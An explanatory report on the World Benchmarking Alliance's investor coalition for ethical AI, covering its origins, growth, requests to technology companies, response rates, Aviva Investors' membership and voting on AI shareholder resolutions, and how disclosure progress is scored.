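# Aviva Investors and the World Benchmarking Alliance's investor coalition on ethical AI

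## What is the coalition, and how did it grow out of a benchmark of technology companies?

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI is a group of investors and civil society organisations that presses large technology companies to publish their principles for developing, buying or using artificial intelligence, and to show how they apply them. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit that ranks the world's largest companies on their effects on people and the environment, launched the coalition in September 2022 and still convenes it. Its members include Aviva Investors, the asset management arm of the British insurer Aviva. Aviva helped found WBA, but Aviva Investors is not one of the four firms that lead the coalition's investor side.

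### Why companies listen to shareholders

Pension funds, insurers and private savers pay asset managers a fee to invest their money in shares, bonds and other assets. Shares usually come with votes, which shareholders use to elect a company's directors. In many countries, shareholders who hold enough shares can also put resolutions to the annual meeting. The manager often casts its clients' votes, so a company has reason to heed a letter from a large manager, which can vote against the board or sell its shares.

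"Engagement" is investors' term for the private dialogue in which they ask a company to change a policy, a practice or something it discloses. The person who answers usually works in investor relations, the department that deals with shareholders. *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the World Benchmarking Alliance's progress report on the coalition, describes these departments as "a blessing and a curse", because they can either bring the company's human rights or AI specialists into the conversation or keep investors away from them. If talking fails, investors can escalate, for instance by going to the board, publicly naming the company for not responding or filing a resolution.

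All this gives an investor a hearing, but far less than control. A single manager rarely owns more than a few per cent of a very large company, which is a large part of the reason to act as a group. This approach also works poorly on companies in which the members hold no shares. In the 2025 report, WBA said that AI startups were outside the direct influence of investors in public markets, but suggested that those investors could still advise other initiatives on how to approach the startups.

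### The benchmark

WBA publishes its rankings for free and bases them on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Its full list has 2,000 companies, which make up nearly half of global GDP according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its technology ranking, the Digital Inclusion Benchmark, covered 100 companies in its first edition in 2020, 150 in 2021 and 200 from 2023. These companies are hardware makers, telecoms operators, and software and IT services firms.

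WBA scores these companies in four areas:

- **Access:** what the company does to bring digital technology within everyone's reach.
- **Skills:** what it does to improve people's digital skills, from the basic level up, including by connecting schools.
- **Trustworthy use:** how it protects the safety and digital rights of the people who use its products.
- **Innovation:** whether it develops technology openly, ethically and inclusively. The ethics of AI falls under this heading.

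WBA's researchers work from public evidence. Before the scores become final, they show each company a draft of the findings, and the company can point them to further public documents. The benchmark therefore mostly measures disclosure. A company gets no credit for careful internal rules on AI if it keeps them private, but it gets some credit for publishing good principles even if they don't affect its engineers' work. This matters because the coalition took its first goal directly from the benchmark.

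The second edition came out in December 2021. WBA's *Enthusiastic about AI benefits, the industry is failing to consider the risks* reported that many companies had written pages about the benefits of AI, but only 20 of the 150 had committed to publicly available principles for it. WBA called the number "chilling", given the evidence of harm from facial recognition and from algorithms that spread incendiary material.

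The slow progress was arguably worse than the low number of companies with ethical AI principles. In 2020, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) found such principles at 14 of the first 100 companies it assessed. When it checked the same 100 a year later, the total was 15, with Adobe the only addition. In its 2025 report, WBA gives this slow pace as the reason for forming the coalition.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), the coalition's first progress report, gives the figure for the 2021 edition as 20 of 150 in one passage and 33 in another. Progress since 2021 therefore looks quite different depending on which figure is the baseline.

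### From a finding to a campaign

WBA already had a plan for acting on a finding like this. In *Launch of the Collective Impact Coalitions*, it had announced that from 2021 it would gather its "Allies", the organisations that support its work, into groups that each take up one problem. WBA first prioritises, picking an issue from its benchmark research and its contacts with companies. It then mobilises the Allies by convening them, setting a goal and dividing up the roles. Finally, the members execute, working with the companies that lead and trying to hold the laggards to account.

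*How bringing stakeholders together can influence companies and facilitate action*, an extract from the 2023 annual report of the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), describes these coalitions as "time-bound" and allows for other organisations to take them over. In 2025, WBA decided to close a sister coalition, on violence and harassment in supply chains, ahead of schedule.

Because the benchmark came first, investors get comparable evidence on 200 companies without having to collect it themselves. They can tell a company what it fails to publish and which competitors do publish it. The drawback is that one organisation chooses the issue, supplies the evidence, convenes the campaign and then measures the result with its own benchmark.

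WBA moved from evidence to campaign on AI in about nine months. On 14 April 2022 it held a panel on the finding at a United Nations forum on the information society. According to WBA's *Multi-stakeholder collaboration for responsible and ethical artificial intelligence* (2022), the speakers included the chief executive of the Swiss investor body Ethos Foundation, an analyst from the ratings firm EthicsGrade and a manager of AI ethics at Sony. Ethos and EthicsGrade appear in the coalition's later membership lists.

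The investors then published a statement asking companies to disclose a commitment to AI principles. In the launch release, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2022) says that the coalition published the statement in April 2022, but the PDF of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2022) is dated July 2022 and lists the participants as of that month. The most likely explanation is that WBA issued the text in April and reissued it as more investors signed. The web version supports this, since its wording is almost identical but the signatories' assets have risen from $6.3 trillion to $6.9 trillion.

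WBA also wrote to the 130 companies without a commitment and asked them to make one. According to the launch release, it began contacting them in August 2022, so the letters came after the investors' statement. Seven companies replied straight away.

The group had existed for some months when it launched publicly on 27 September 2022 as the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion. Two asset managers, Fidelity International and the American firm Boston Common, led the investors. After the launch, investors were to take the matter up with technology companies in their own portfolios. As shareholders, they could continue the correspondence that WBA had started while researching its ranking.

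### The civil society side

The coalition also has a second group of members, which tends to get less attention than the investors and their trillions in assets. In 2023 this group had twelve organisations, led by Women at the Table, a gender equality organisation based in Geneva. The label "civil society" fits them only loosely, because they include research centres, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and businesses such as EthicsGrade, as well as digital rights groups such as Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative.

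The group works from its own statement, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Joint Statement on the Responsible and Ethically beneficial design, development and use* of AI, which is similar to the investors' statement but puts more weight on human rights and less on lost revenue. Its members have worked mainly on policy, and in early 2023 they made a joint submission to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that the United Nations adopted in 2024.

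Investors hold most of the conversations with companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) admitted in its 2023 annual report that bringing investors and civil society members together had been hard, and it planned a separate strategy for the civil society members that would include more voices from underrepresented countries. By the end of 2025, WBA instead recommended that investors and advocacy groups pursue the same goal in parallel, because investors have financial leverage and advocacy groups know the cases of harm. It warned that drawing shareholders into existing advocacy campaigns could backfire where regulators are hostile to collective pressure.

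### How large it is

WBA's own documents disagree on how many members the coalition started with. In the launch release, WBA counted 39 members, "which include" the two lead investors and 29 financial institutions with $6.3 trillion, though it isn't clear whether the 29 include the two. A year later, in its first progress report, WBA put the launch group at 45 members, made up of 33 investors and 12 civil society groups, with more than $6.9 trillion. The 2025 report gives 44 members and 32 investors. WBA's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition* gives 33 investors and 12 groups at the launch in one paragraph and 44 members in a later one.

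WBA wrote in 2023 that the coalition had 34 investors, but the list below that sentence names only 32. Those 32 plus 12 civil society groups would make the total of 44. The remaining differences between the counts may come from organisations that joined in the weeks around the launch. They are too small to change the conclusion that the number of investors has roughly doubled.

Much of that growth seems to have come early. WBA's 2023 annual report puts the number of investors at 50, compared with 34 in the progress report of that September. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion and 14 civil society groups, 78 organisations in all. WBA attributes the growth to investors who wanted guidance on AI and a way to talk to the companies they own. Joining is also easy, because there is no fee and WBA accepts any organisation that can show a commitment to act on ethical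 AI, except "real-economy companies", the kind of business the coalition might approach. Members tend to stay, and 31 of the 32 investors on the 2023 list are still on the 2025 one. The 2025 list has 64 names, but a footnote marks the Church of England Pensions Board as a former member, so the current number was probably 63.

The coalition's total in trillions of dollars covers all the assets its members look after, including bonds, property and shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't show how much of any technology company they own. The 2022 statement labelled the total "AUM/AUA", and AUA normally stands for assets under advice or administration, which a firm does not itself invest. The total also varies by source. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported investor network, gave the coalition its human rights award in 2025 and credited the same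 64 investors with $8.7 trillion (PRI, 2025).

WBA broadened the coalition's task as it grew. In Phase I, from 2022 to early 2024, the investors asked companies for little more than published AI principles. Phase II opened in February 2024 with a new investor statement, and by then WBA had renamed the group the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. Investors now also ask who inside the company oversees AI, how the company applies its principles and whether it studies AI's effects on human rights.

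The coalition's leadership also grew. Candriam, a European asset manager, joined the investors' steering committee and brought in the members of its existing facial recognition initiative. Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, became the fourth lead investor in 2025, and Paradigm Initiative now leads the civil society group with Women at the Table. WBA added working groups for chip and hardware makers, telecoms operators and online platforms. It also created an observer status for other investor initiatives, because companies had begun to cite "engagement fatigue" when several groups wrote to them about the same issue.

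WBA does much of the work of running the coalition. It supplies the data, arranges quarterly meetings, collects the investors' reports on their conversations with companies, and gives them access to a shared platform that tracks progress with each company. Its finances therefore matter to the coalition. WBA called 2025 the most challenging year in its history. Its funding shrank, 49 staff left, and it dissolved its single-field teams and reorganised its 85 remaining roles. It still intends to extend its assessment of AI from technology companies to all 2,000 companies on its list, if it can find the money.

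In that annual report, published in March 2026, the coalition still had 64 investors, 14 civil society groups and $11.3 trillion, the same as in November 2025. The campaign has continued since, and by November 2026 the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Latest insights* page listed a 2026 investor statement on ethical AI, after those of 2022 and 2024.

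## What part has Aviva Investors played?

Aviva Investors is a participating member of the coalition, and it has voted for most of the shareholder resolutions on AI at companies that the coalition approached. Little else about its role is public. In its progress reports, WBA doesn't assign Aviva Investors a company or credit it with a result, and Aviva Investors doesn't mention the coalition in its articles on the 2025 and 2026 voting seasons.

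### Aviva and the founding of WBA

Aviva's tie to WBA predates the coalition. In 2018 Aviva launched WBA with the Index Initiative, which developed company rankings, and the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work. Mark Wilson, then chief executive of the parent company Aviva plc, presented the new body to the public, according to Responsible Investor's *RI Interview*. Madeleine Cuff reported on the New York launch in *World Benchmarking Alliance launches to shine spotlight on ESG issues* and called Aviva the sponsor. Aviva argued at the time that a league table would help smaller investors see how large companies perform on social and environmental matters.

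Aviva Investors, Aviva's asset management arm, writes on its website that it "catalysed the development" of WBA. A presentation by its chief executive, Mark Versey, includes the launches of WBA and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark on a timeline of the firm's milestones (Aviva Investors, 2022). "Catalysed" is vague, and it doesn't separate what the asset manager did from what its parent paid for.

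Given this history, it is unsurprising that Aviva Investors joined the coalition, which uses WBA's data in the way Aviva had hoped investors would. WBA's founding came four years before the coalition's launch, so it doesn't show what the firm did after joining.

### A member, but not a lead

Aviva Investors appears in the coalition member lists that the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) published in September 2023 and December 2025. It is third in the 2023 list, directly below the two lead investors. It is near the top again in the 2025 list, but without the "co-lead" label that four other firms carry. Neither list is alphabetical, and WBA doesn't explain the order. The firm's high place could mean that it joined early, or the order may have no significance.

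The lists also don't show whether Aviva Investors signed the investor statements of 2022, 2024 and 2026. Joining the coalition is separate from signing a statement, though most members have probably done both. The World Benchmarking Alliance's general page about the coalition shows the participating investors of February 2024 only as a block of logos. When PRI gave the coalition its 2025 award, it named the four lead investors and grouped everyone else as "other members".

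The lead investors sit on a steering committee that guides the investor side of the coalition. The participating investors share the work of contacting companies, mostly in small groups. Dan Neale of the Church Commissioners for England, another participating investor, praised the freedom to approach companies alone or with others. Investors can learn how a chip maker, for example, answered without speaking to it themselves, through the reports, quarterly meetings and shared platform that WBA organises.

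Members also get some training. In 2024 and 2025, the teachers included the digital rights group Access Now and two researchers who had helped Ranking Digital Rights, a project that assesses technology companies, develop its methods for AI giants. In the sector working groups, investors compare similar companies' answers and discuss which standards are reasonable for those companies.

A participating investor can therefore benefit substantially from the coalition without leading any dialogues, and WBA's member lists don't show what each member does. WBA wrote that all 64 investors were "actively engaging with technology companies" in November 2025, but the 64 include a former member, so it's hard to treat this as a finding about each firm.

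Some participating investors are clearly very active. Sarasin & Partners, a British asset manager, has no seat on the steering committee, but its *Shaping the future of ethical AI* describes the firm as a lead investor for the coalition's dialogue with Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sarasin coordinated a joint letter to senior executives, voted against several directors at the 2024 annual meeting and supported resolutions on AI. Alphabet replied with links to material on its AI principles, its privacy practices and its red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Sarasin welcomed the reply but still had several concerns.

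Aviva Investors may have done the same at another company, or it may only have attended meetings. WBA's publications on the coalition are consistent with either.

### What Aviva Investors reports about its own work

AI was not among the firm's main priorities in the coalition's first full year. Aviva Investors (2023) listed its three priorities for engagement and voting as the cost-of-living crisis, the move to a low-carbon economy and the loss of nature. A year later, Aviva Investors (2024) grouped its votes under climate, people and "earth", and said it had set up dedicated engagement programmes for all three. Work on AI and human rights could fit under "people", but the figures don't show it separately.

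In March 2025, Aviva Investors (2025) predicted more shareholder resolutions in "emerging fields where risks are less understood", such as AI and biodiversity. It planned to judge these proposals by their effect on a company's long-term value, and to prioritise governance, transparency and accountability.

Aviva Investors' review of that season, *The power of governance* (2025), contains case studies on pay and climate but none on AI. This omission alone proves little, since the firm voted on 48,994 resolutions in the first half of 2025 and could discuss only a handful. However, the review openly discusses the firm's part in another coalition and has no comparable account of the AI coalition. Aviva Investors says it is a member of the Good Work Coalition, which works with the campaign group ShareAction on employees' pay, and explains its votes on pay resolutions at three British retailers.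 It opposed the resolution at Marks & Spencer, which already paid its direct employees the Real Living Wage, a voluntary pay standard. It supported the one at JD Sports, which didn't, and abstained at Next because the company had been receptive in private talks.

Aviva Investors (2026) went a little further, saying it had seen more resolutions to improve the governance of AI in the first half of 2026 and had "widely supported" them, though it named no companies. The remark comes in a passage on governance resolutions. The firm's support for these rose from 33.1% to 45.6% in a year, while its support for social resolutions fell from 36.3% to 24.6%. Aviva Investors doesn't say whether it would class a resolution on AI and human rights as governance or social, so the remark may not cover the coalition's requests on human rights.

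The web summary of Aviva Investors' "Sustainability review 2025" mentions neither the coalition nor any dialogue on AI. If the firm has described its work for the coalition in detail, it most likely did so in the full version of that review, the annual reviews for 2022 and 2023, or the quarterly stewardship updates. The firm's *Policies* page lists the 2022 and 2023 reviews at more than 130 pages each, and its *Long-standing experience in sustainable investing* page includes the update for the second quarter of 2026.

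### How it has voted on AI

The most specific evidence comes from outside the firm. In *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, Stewart and Meng (2025) collected the votes of 35 asset managers on 15 AI resolutions at American companies, at meetings held from December 2023 to February 2025. Aviva supported 12 of the 15, including 11 of the 13 at companies that the coalition approached.

The last column of the table gives support among independent shareholders. It leaves out founders, executives, directors and strategic investors, who can outvote everyone else at companies such as Meta.

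| Company and meeting | What the resolution asked for | Aviva's vote | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Make a board committee responsible for overseeing AI | For | 19% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | For | 46% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | 48% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | For | 11% |
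| Apple, February 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | For | 38% |
| Apple, February 2025 | Report on the ethics of acquiring and using data for AI | For | 12% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | For | 54% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | 46% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | For | 21% |
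| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the risks of providing AI for oil and gas production | Against | 10% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sourcing of data for AI | Against | 36% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on AI use, board oversight and ethical guidelines | For | 43% |
| Chipotle (not approached) | Report on the effects of automation and AI on workers | Against | 19% |
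| Warner Bros. Discovery (not approached) | Report on AI use, board oversight and ethical guidelines | For | 24% |

Several of these requests resemble the coalition's own. The 2024 Apple resolution and the Netflix resolution asked the companies to disclose any ethical guidelines they had adopted for AI, which is nearly what the coalition wanted in Phase I. The two resolutions on advertising asked for human rights impact assessments, which the coalition added to its own requests in Phase II.

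Aviva's published reasons are mostly about financial risk and gaps in disclosure. It supported the board oversight resolution at Alphabet because the resolution clarified an existing committee's duties without creating a new structure. At Microsoft, it wanted to know how well the company's measures against misinformation worked. Stewart and Meng print nearly the same reason for the human rights vote at Alphabet as for the board oversight vote, and it doesn't fit the human rights resolution. Aberdeen's reasons are duplicated in the same way, so this is probably a copying error, and Aviva's actual reason is unknown. None of the reasons they quote from Aviva mentions the coalition.

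Aviva doesn't seem to support AI resolutions automatically. Apple and Microsoft faced almost the same request, for a report on the risks of improperly using outside data to train AI. Aviva supported it at Apple, citing a lawsuit over eavesdropping by the Siri assistant and the copyright cases against Apple's partner OpenAI. It opposed the request at Microsoft because it considered the company's existing practices sufficient. Other shareholders gave the request three times as much support at Microsoft as at Apple.

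Comparison with other managers suggests that the coalition's influence doesn't explain this record. Aviva's 80% is close to the average of 77% for the 15 European managers in the study, and far above the American average of 30%. Seven of the 15 Europeans are on WBA's 2025 member list. Their individual support rates average 72%, against 82% for the eight non-members. Fidelity International, which has led the coalition from the start, supported only 8 of the 14 resolutions it voted on, while Allianz Global Investors, which isn't a member, supported all 15. These groups are small, and the gap between them may well be chance. But nothing here suggests that membership made a manager more likely to support a resolution on AI, and Aviva might have voted the same way if it had never joined.

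### Why one member's contribution is hard to see

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) reports the coalition's results by company, marking whether each one responded to investors between 2022 and 2025. A brief acknowledgment gets the same mark as a long exchange, and WBA doesn't publish who wrote to the company or who attended the meeting. The more detailed record is on the platform for members. Some of this secrecy results from the method, because WBA offers companies a confidential conversation as an alternative to public scrutiny. But the Sarasin case shows that a member can describe its own part publicly.

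Even a full list of names wouldn't show how much credit each investor deserves. If five managers sign a letter asking a company for AI principles and the company publishes them six months later, all five can report a success. But there has been only one change, and the company may have been planning it before the letter arrived.

Aviva Investors counts group meetings and correspondence, as well as one-to-one meetings, as "substantive" engagements, so a joint call through the coalition could qualify. It defines an outcome as a change in a company's behaviour that is in line with an earlier request from Aviva Investors, but the request doesn't have to have caused the change. If Aviva Investors reported an outcome on AI, a reader would still need to know who else had asked for the same thing, and what the company had already decided to do, to judge its influence.

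## Which companies did the investors approach, what did they ask, and who answered?

Between 2022 and late 2025, the coalition's investors approached roughly 77 large technology companies to discuss AI. Of these, 52 replied, some with little more than an acknowledgment, and 31 agreed to a virtual meeting. Among the large American cloud companies, only Microsoft had a substantive discussion with the investors. The investors' requests grew more demanding over that period.

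### Phase I: one request and four questions

The investors began with 44 of the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark, focusing on those without public AI principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance didn't list the 44 in its 2023 progress report, so readers can't tell which of them answered that year.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's 2022 investor statement contains a single specific request: that companies disclose a commitment to abide by principles for ethical AI. The investors called this "a first step", and it was an easy one, since a company could comply without changing how it builds anything. In private they asked for more. Four questions guided the conversations:

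1. How does the company define AI, and what part does AI play in its business and strategy?
2. How does it take ethics into account when it develops and deploys AI?
3. How does it govern the ethical side of AI, and who is responsible for oversight?
4. Is it considering a public commitment to AI principles, or already preparing one?

Several companies answered the third question by describing board committees. The investors rarely learned which teams below the board wrote the policies or how those teams could escalate concerns. They also asked whether business customers had to follow the companies' ethical guidelines, and how the companies had vetted the AI firms they bought. The investors found little evidence of consistent checks in either case, and few sellers thought it was their job to monitor how customers used their models.

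By September 2023, 28 of the 44 companies had responded and 11 had either not replied or declined to talk, which leaves five unaccounted for. WBA gives the total as 41 in another passage, which would leave two.

### The dispute over whether AI is material

Several companies that declined said the risks of AI were not material to their business or didn't apply to it at all. Investors call an issue material when it matters enough to influence their decisions, traditionally because it affects a company's finances. The argument was most common among media and communications firms that build equipment or infrastructure for internet and television access.

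WBA first replied that companies of this kind are known to use AI for recommendations, voice control, smart home systems and chatbots, and that some advertise these uses on their own websites. WBA also appealed to "double materiality", the view that companies should report on their effects on people, the economy and the environment as well as threats to their own profits.

The factual reply works against a company that claims to have nothing to do with AI, but less well against one that uses a chatbot and considers the risk small. Investors could also use double materiality to argue with the second company, but only if it accepts the concept, and WBA acknowledged that there is no universally accepted definition of a material issue. One of WBA's examples is more persuasive. A large cloud company told investors that it avoided "controversial" uses of AI such as biometrics, while also buying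 and integrating AI products. Without published rules, nobody outside the company can tell which uses it considers controversial.

The dispute continued in Phase II, mostly with chip makers. One told investors that its role was limited to giving AI developers efficient, fast and reliable chips. Others said they used AI only internally and on a small scale, so a commitment wasn't warranted. The World Benchmarking Alliance pointed out in its 2025 report that Nvidia and Qualcomm had published detailed policies on ethical AI, so chip makers evidently disagree among themselves. But it conceded that for the chip industry's equipment suppliers, the relevance of AI ethics "can be difficult to evidence". The risks it lists for them, such as poorly tested algorithms that reduce a factory's yield, are mostly ordinary business risks with little connection to human rights.

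### What the investors have asked for since 2024

WBA raised the requests partly because companies seemed to be doing little to act on their AI principles. Of the 52 companies that had published such principles by September 2023, only six could show that they considered AI in their human rights impact assessments. In ESG Investor's *WBA Sharpens Ethical AI Focus*, WBA's Jan Rydzak called this a "disappointing finding". He also said many investors weren't sure what to ask for, and he hoped one pioneering company could become the reference point for the others.

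The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) asks companies to put in place and publicly disclose four things:

- **Principles** that guide how the company develops, deploys or buys AI.
- **Governance**, meaning strong oversight of AI across the value chain.
- **Implementation**, with specific tools and programmes that apply the principles to products and services.
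- **Impact assessment**, with an emphasis on human rights and on high-risk uses.

In their conversations with companies, the investors also used a longer set of expectations, which WBA printed as an annex to its 2025 report. They wanted a company's board to take responsibility for AI and receive training in it. The body that governs AI should include outside experts and be able to veto or change products. Impact assessments should be regular, draw on the views of different stakeholders, and end in a published summary and steps to reduce the risks. Companies were also expected to show evidence that their red-team testing was effective, and to use external consultants for it if possible.

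A veto over products is a far bigger demand than anything in the 2024 statement. However, WBA describes the whole annex as flexible and more relevant to some companies than others, so a company that fell short on one item hadn't necessarily refused a request.

The investors treated facial recognition separately. The World Benchmarking Alliance announced in *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024) that Candriam would coordinate this work. The investors later designed specific approaches for companies that sell the technology. PRI's account of the coalition adds another theme, which is whether people harmed by a company's technology have a way to complain and obtain a remedy.

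It isn't clear how much the 2026 investor statement changes. In its July 2026 blog post *AI governance at a crossroads*, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) wrote that investors were engaging companies on governance, transparency, human rights due diligence and risk management. The 2024 requests and the annex already covered all of these, and the post doesn't mention a new statement. *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations*, by Royal London Asset Management, another coalition member, links to the 2024 version. If the new statement does contain further requests, they most likely concern impact assessments, because WBA had already tightened its own criteria for such assessments by January 2026.

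### The companies on the 2025 list

In their 2024 statement, the investors said they planned to extend their work to all 200 companies in the benchmark, but they approached fewer than half. The published totals differ slightly. WBA's 2025 report gives 81 in one passage and 76 in others, and PRI gives 80. The report's table of individual companies lists 77, which matches the 52 that responded plus the 25 that didn't, so 77 is probably right. The response rate is 68% with either 76 or 77.

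WBA also gives totals for three sectors. The last row below is the full list minus those three sectors, so its numbers are approximate.

| Sector | Approached | Responded | Examples that responded | Examples that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electronics | 20 | 16 | ASML, TSMC, Micron, Nokia | Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Analog Devices |
| Telecoms | 20 | 15 | Verizon, Comcast, Telstra, Vodafone | Deutsche Telekom, América Móvil, Bharti Airtel, Jio, MTN |
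| Software and platforms | 17 | 10 | Microsoft, SAP, Alibaba, Tencent | Meta, Snap |
| Others | About 20 | About 11 | Uber, Grab | Netflix, Spotify, Airbnb, eBay |

WBA concluded that companies outside the core technology industries were less ready to talk than many of their peers. The overall response rates support this only weakly, since about 55% of the "others" responded, compared with 59% of the software companies. The pattern is clearer within some industries. None of the three entertainment and streaming companies answered, and Uber was the only ride-hailing firm to keep up a dialogue.

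Some of the telecoms firms that ignored the coalition had talked to other investor groups about related subjects. They may therefore have been choosing which group to deal with, rather than refusing to discuss technology with shareholders in general.

The better conversations went into some detail. Microsoft gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Investors asked software companies for case studies and numbers showing whether their risk management worked, and asked who is responsible when a customer modifies a model. They also discussed harm to children, work in conflict zones and people's ability to opt out of having their data used for generative AI.

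WBA's examples of good practice show the kind of answer it was looking for. Nokia screens all its AI uses and brings in a human rights expert when the screening flags a risk. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, waited to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant until the underlying model ran in Telstra's own region. It requires training for every employee who uses Copilot.

Some companies engaged with the investors but had not published a separate AI policy or AI principles. Nintendo, which has no separate AI policy, engaged constructively with both the investors and researchers at the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA). It has said publicly that it prefers to keep generative AI out of its game design. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Uber also answered the investors. WBA's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, published the month after the 2025 report, found that all four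 still had no public AI principles.

### What counts as a response

The 68% response rate is a weak measure of engagement, because WBA counts any acknowledgment as a response. WBA lists Alphabet and Amazon as responsive in its table, but also writes that Microsoft was the only large American cloud company to go beyond "cursory acknowledgment" in Phase II. It also lists Grab as having responded, although it elsewhere describes the company as "unresponsive or uninterested".

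The marks also seem to miss some companies that responded. SoftBank counts as unresponsive throughout 2022 to 2025, but according to WBA's 2023 report it took part in the coalition's launch. WBA cites Apple and Nvidia as examples of chip and electronics companies that were unresponsive or unwilling to engage, but adds that some companies in this group had held a productive first conversation in 2024. If Apple or Nvidia was one of those, it should have received a mark for responding.

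Meetings are a better test, and 31 companies, or 40% of the list, agreed to one. But this figure doesn't show how candid the companies were or whether investors met them more than once.

The 68% also combines both phases. In 2025 PRI reported that, in Phase II alone, 37 of 80 companies had replied to the investors' letters and 26 dialogues were active. That is a response rate of 46%, compared with 64% for the 44 companies in Phase I. The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because some companies may have talked to investors without answering a letter. Still, the coalition apparently found it harder to get answers as it approached more companies and asked for more.

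### The silence of the largest companies

The companies with the most influence over AI were among the hardest to reach. At the end of November 2025, Microsoft was the only one of the world's five largest technology companies, by either revenue or market value, that actively engaged with the coalition. Samsung, one of the five largest by revenue, is also marked as having responded but isn't counted as actively engaged, so it presumably didn't say much either. WBA reports that some of the largest companies had ignored the investors for three years, while others had become less willing to talk.

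Nvidia's absence matters because it dominates the market for AI chips, and it was worth more than $5 trillion at its peak in October 2025. Chinese platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent were generally more responsive than their American counterparts. WBA calls the silence of the most influential companies "a major setback" but doesn't explain it. Other investor coalitions have had the same trouble with the same companies, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to this coalition.

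Some companies that didn't answer the investors still published information about their approach to AI. Alphabet, for instance, has issued reports on responsible AI for several years, and WBA cites the company's framework for assessing AI risks as good practice. But the investors had no chance to ask such companies about gaps in what they had published.

### Some answer investors, others answer researchers

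Dozens of companies comment on the drafts that WBA's researchers send them, but many of them do not respond to investors. In WBA's table, 34 companies answered both groups, 18 answered only the investors, 16 answered only the researchers, and nine answered neither. In WBA's text, however, the figures are 17 for investors only and 19 for researchers only.

Several chip makers (ASML, Broadcom, Infineon, Micron and TSMC) talked to the investors but gave the researchers no feedback. Deutsche Telekom, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle gave the researchers feedback but did not talk to the investors. WBA suggests that some companies are more comfortable with a confidential conversation and others with a public assessment, and it recommends choosing the kind of pressure to fit the company.

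This is plausible, but the two columns measure slightly different things. A company is marked as having answered the researchers if it gave feedback on any part of the benchmark, which also covers subjects such as digital skills and access to technology. Such a company may never have discussed AI with them.

WBA also found that companies that answered only its researchers had, on average, twice the revenue of those that answered only investors. In a footnote, it attributes most of this gap to a few of the American giants. The finding therefore shows again that those few companies avoid investors, but it isn't good evidence that larger companies generally do.

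### What happens when a company doesn't answer

In its 2025 report, WBA called for a more prominent role for escalation. It would reserve shareholder resolutions for cases where a very influential company discloses little and there is clear evidence of risk or harm. WBA itself took a milder step by printing the table, which lets anyone see which 25 companies have no mark.

WBA doesn't give voting recommendations, and each investor in the coalition decides for itself whether to go further. Some members have escalated outside the coalition. One of them, the Canadian shareholder association SHARE, led a group of investors behind a resolution at Alphabet and published an appeal, *Alphabet urged to address AI-related risks of targeted ads* (2025). The resolution, like one from the previous year, asked for an independent human rights impact assessment of Google's AI-driven advertising, which is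 close to what the coalition asks for in private.

The next year, more than 40 investors supported a resolution at Alphabet on the risks of governments' use of Google's cloud and AI technology, according to Nolan (2026) in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the resolution against management's wishes.

Shareholder resolutions have become less dependable in the United States, where most of the large companies that did not answer are based. Traditionally, a company that wanted to leave a resolution off the ballot explained its reasons to staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, who also considered the investors' side. According to ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change 2026* (2026), a review by an American association of shareholders, a decision by the regulator led several companies to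 omit members' proposals unilaterally in 2026. Investors can still vote against directors, as Sarasin did at Alphabet, but such a vote conveys much less precisely what they want the company to change.

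## What progress did the coalition report, and how much of it can be credited to investors?

Between March 2023 and January 2026, the number of large technology companies with public AI principles rose from 44 to 77, out of the 200 that WBA assesses. WBA credits the coalition with part of this rise. Its main claim is that 19 of the 44 companies the investors approached in Phase I published their first principles, but WBA's data support a figure closer to 11. The investors probably sped up some of those announcements, though WBA hasn't published evidence showing how many.

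### How WBA scores AI disclosure

In the March 2023 benchmark, AI ethics was only part of a broader indicator on research and development. For its progress report that September, the World Benchmarking Alliance drafted a separate indicator with eight parts, each worth 0.25 points, for a maximum score of 2. A company earns 0.25 points for each of these:

1. It publishes AI principles that apply to the whole group.
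2. It clearly commits to following them.
3. It wrote them itself.
4. It publishes them in a standalone document.
5. Its principles include respect for human rights.
6. It has a committee that oversees the ethics of AI.
7. It explains how it puts the principles into practice.
8. It carries out human rights impact assessments that focus on AI.

A company can therefore earn half the points for a well-presented document without explaining how anyone uses it. Only Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and Telefónica scored the full 2 points in September 2023.

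WBA used these criteria again in 2024 and then replaced them for the January 2026 results. Its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) lists five equally weighted elements: group-wide principles, alignment with a regional or international framework, respect for human rights, impact assessments, and disclosure of how the company governs AI. Companies no longer get partial credit for an element.

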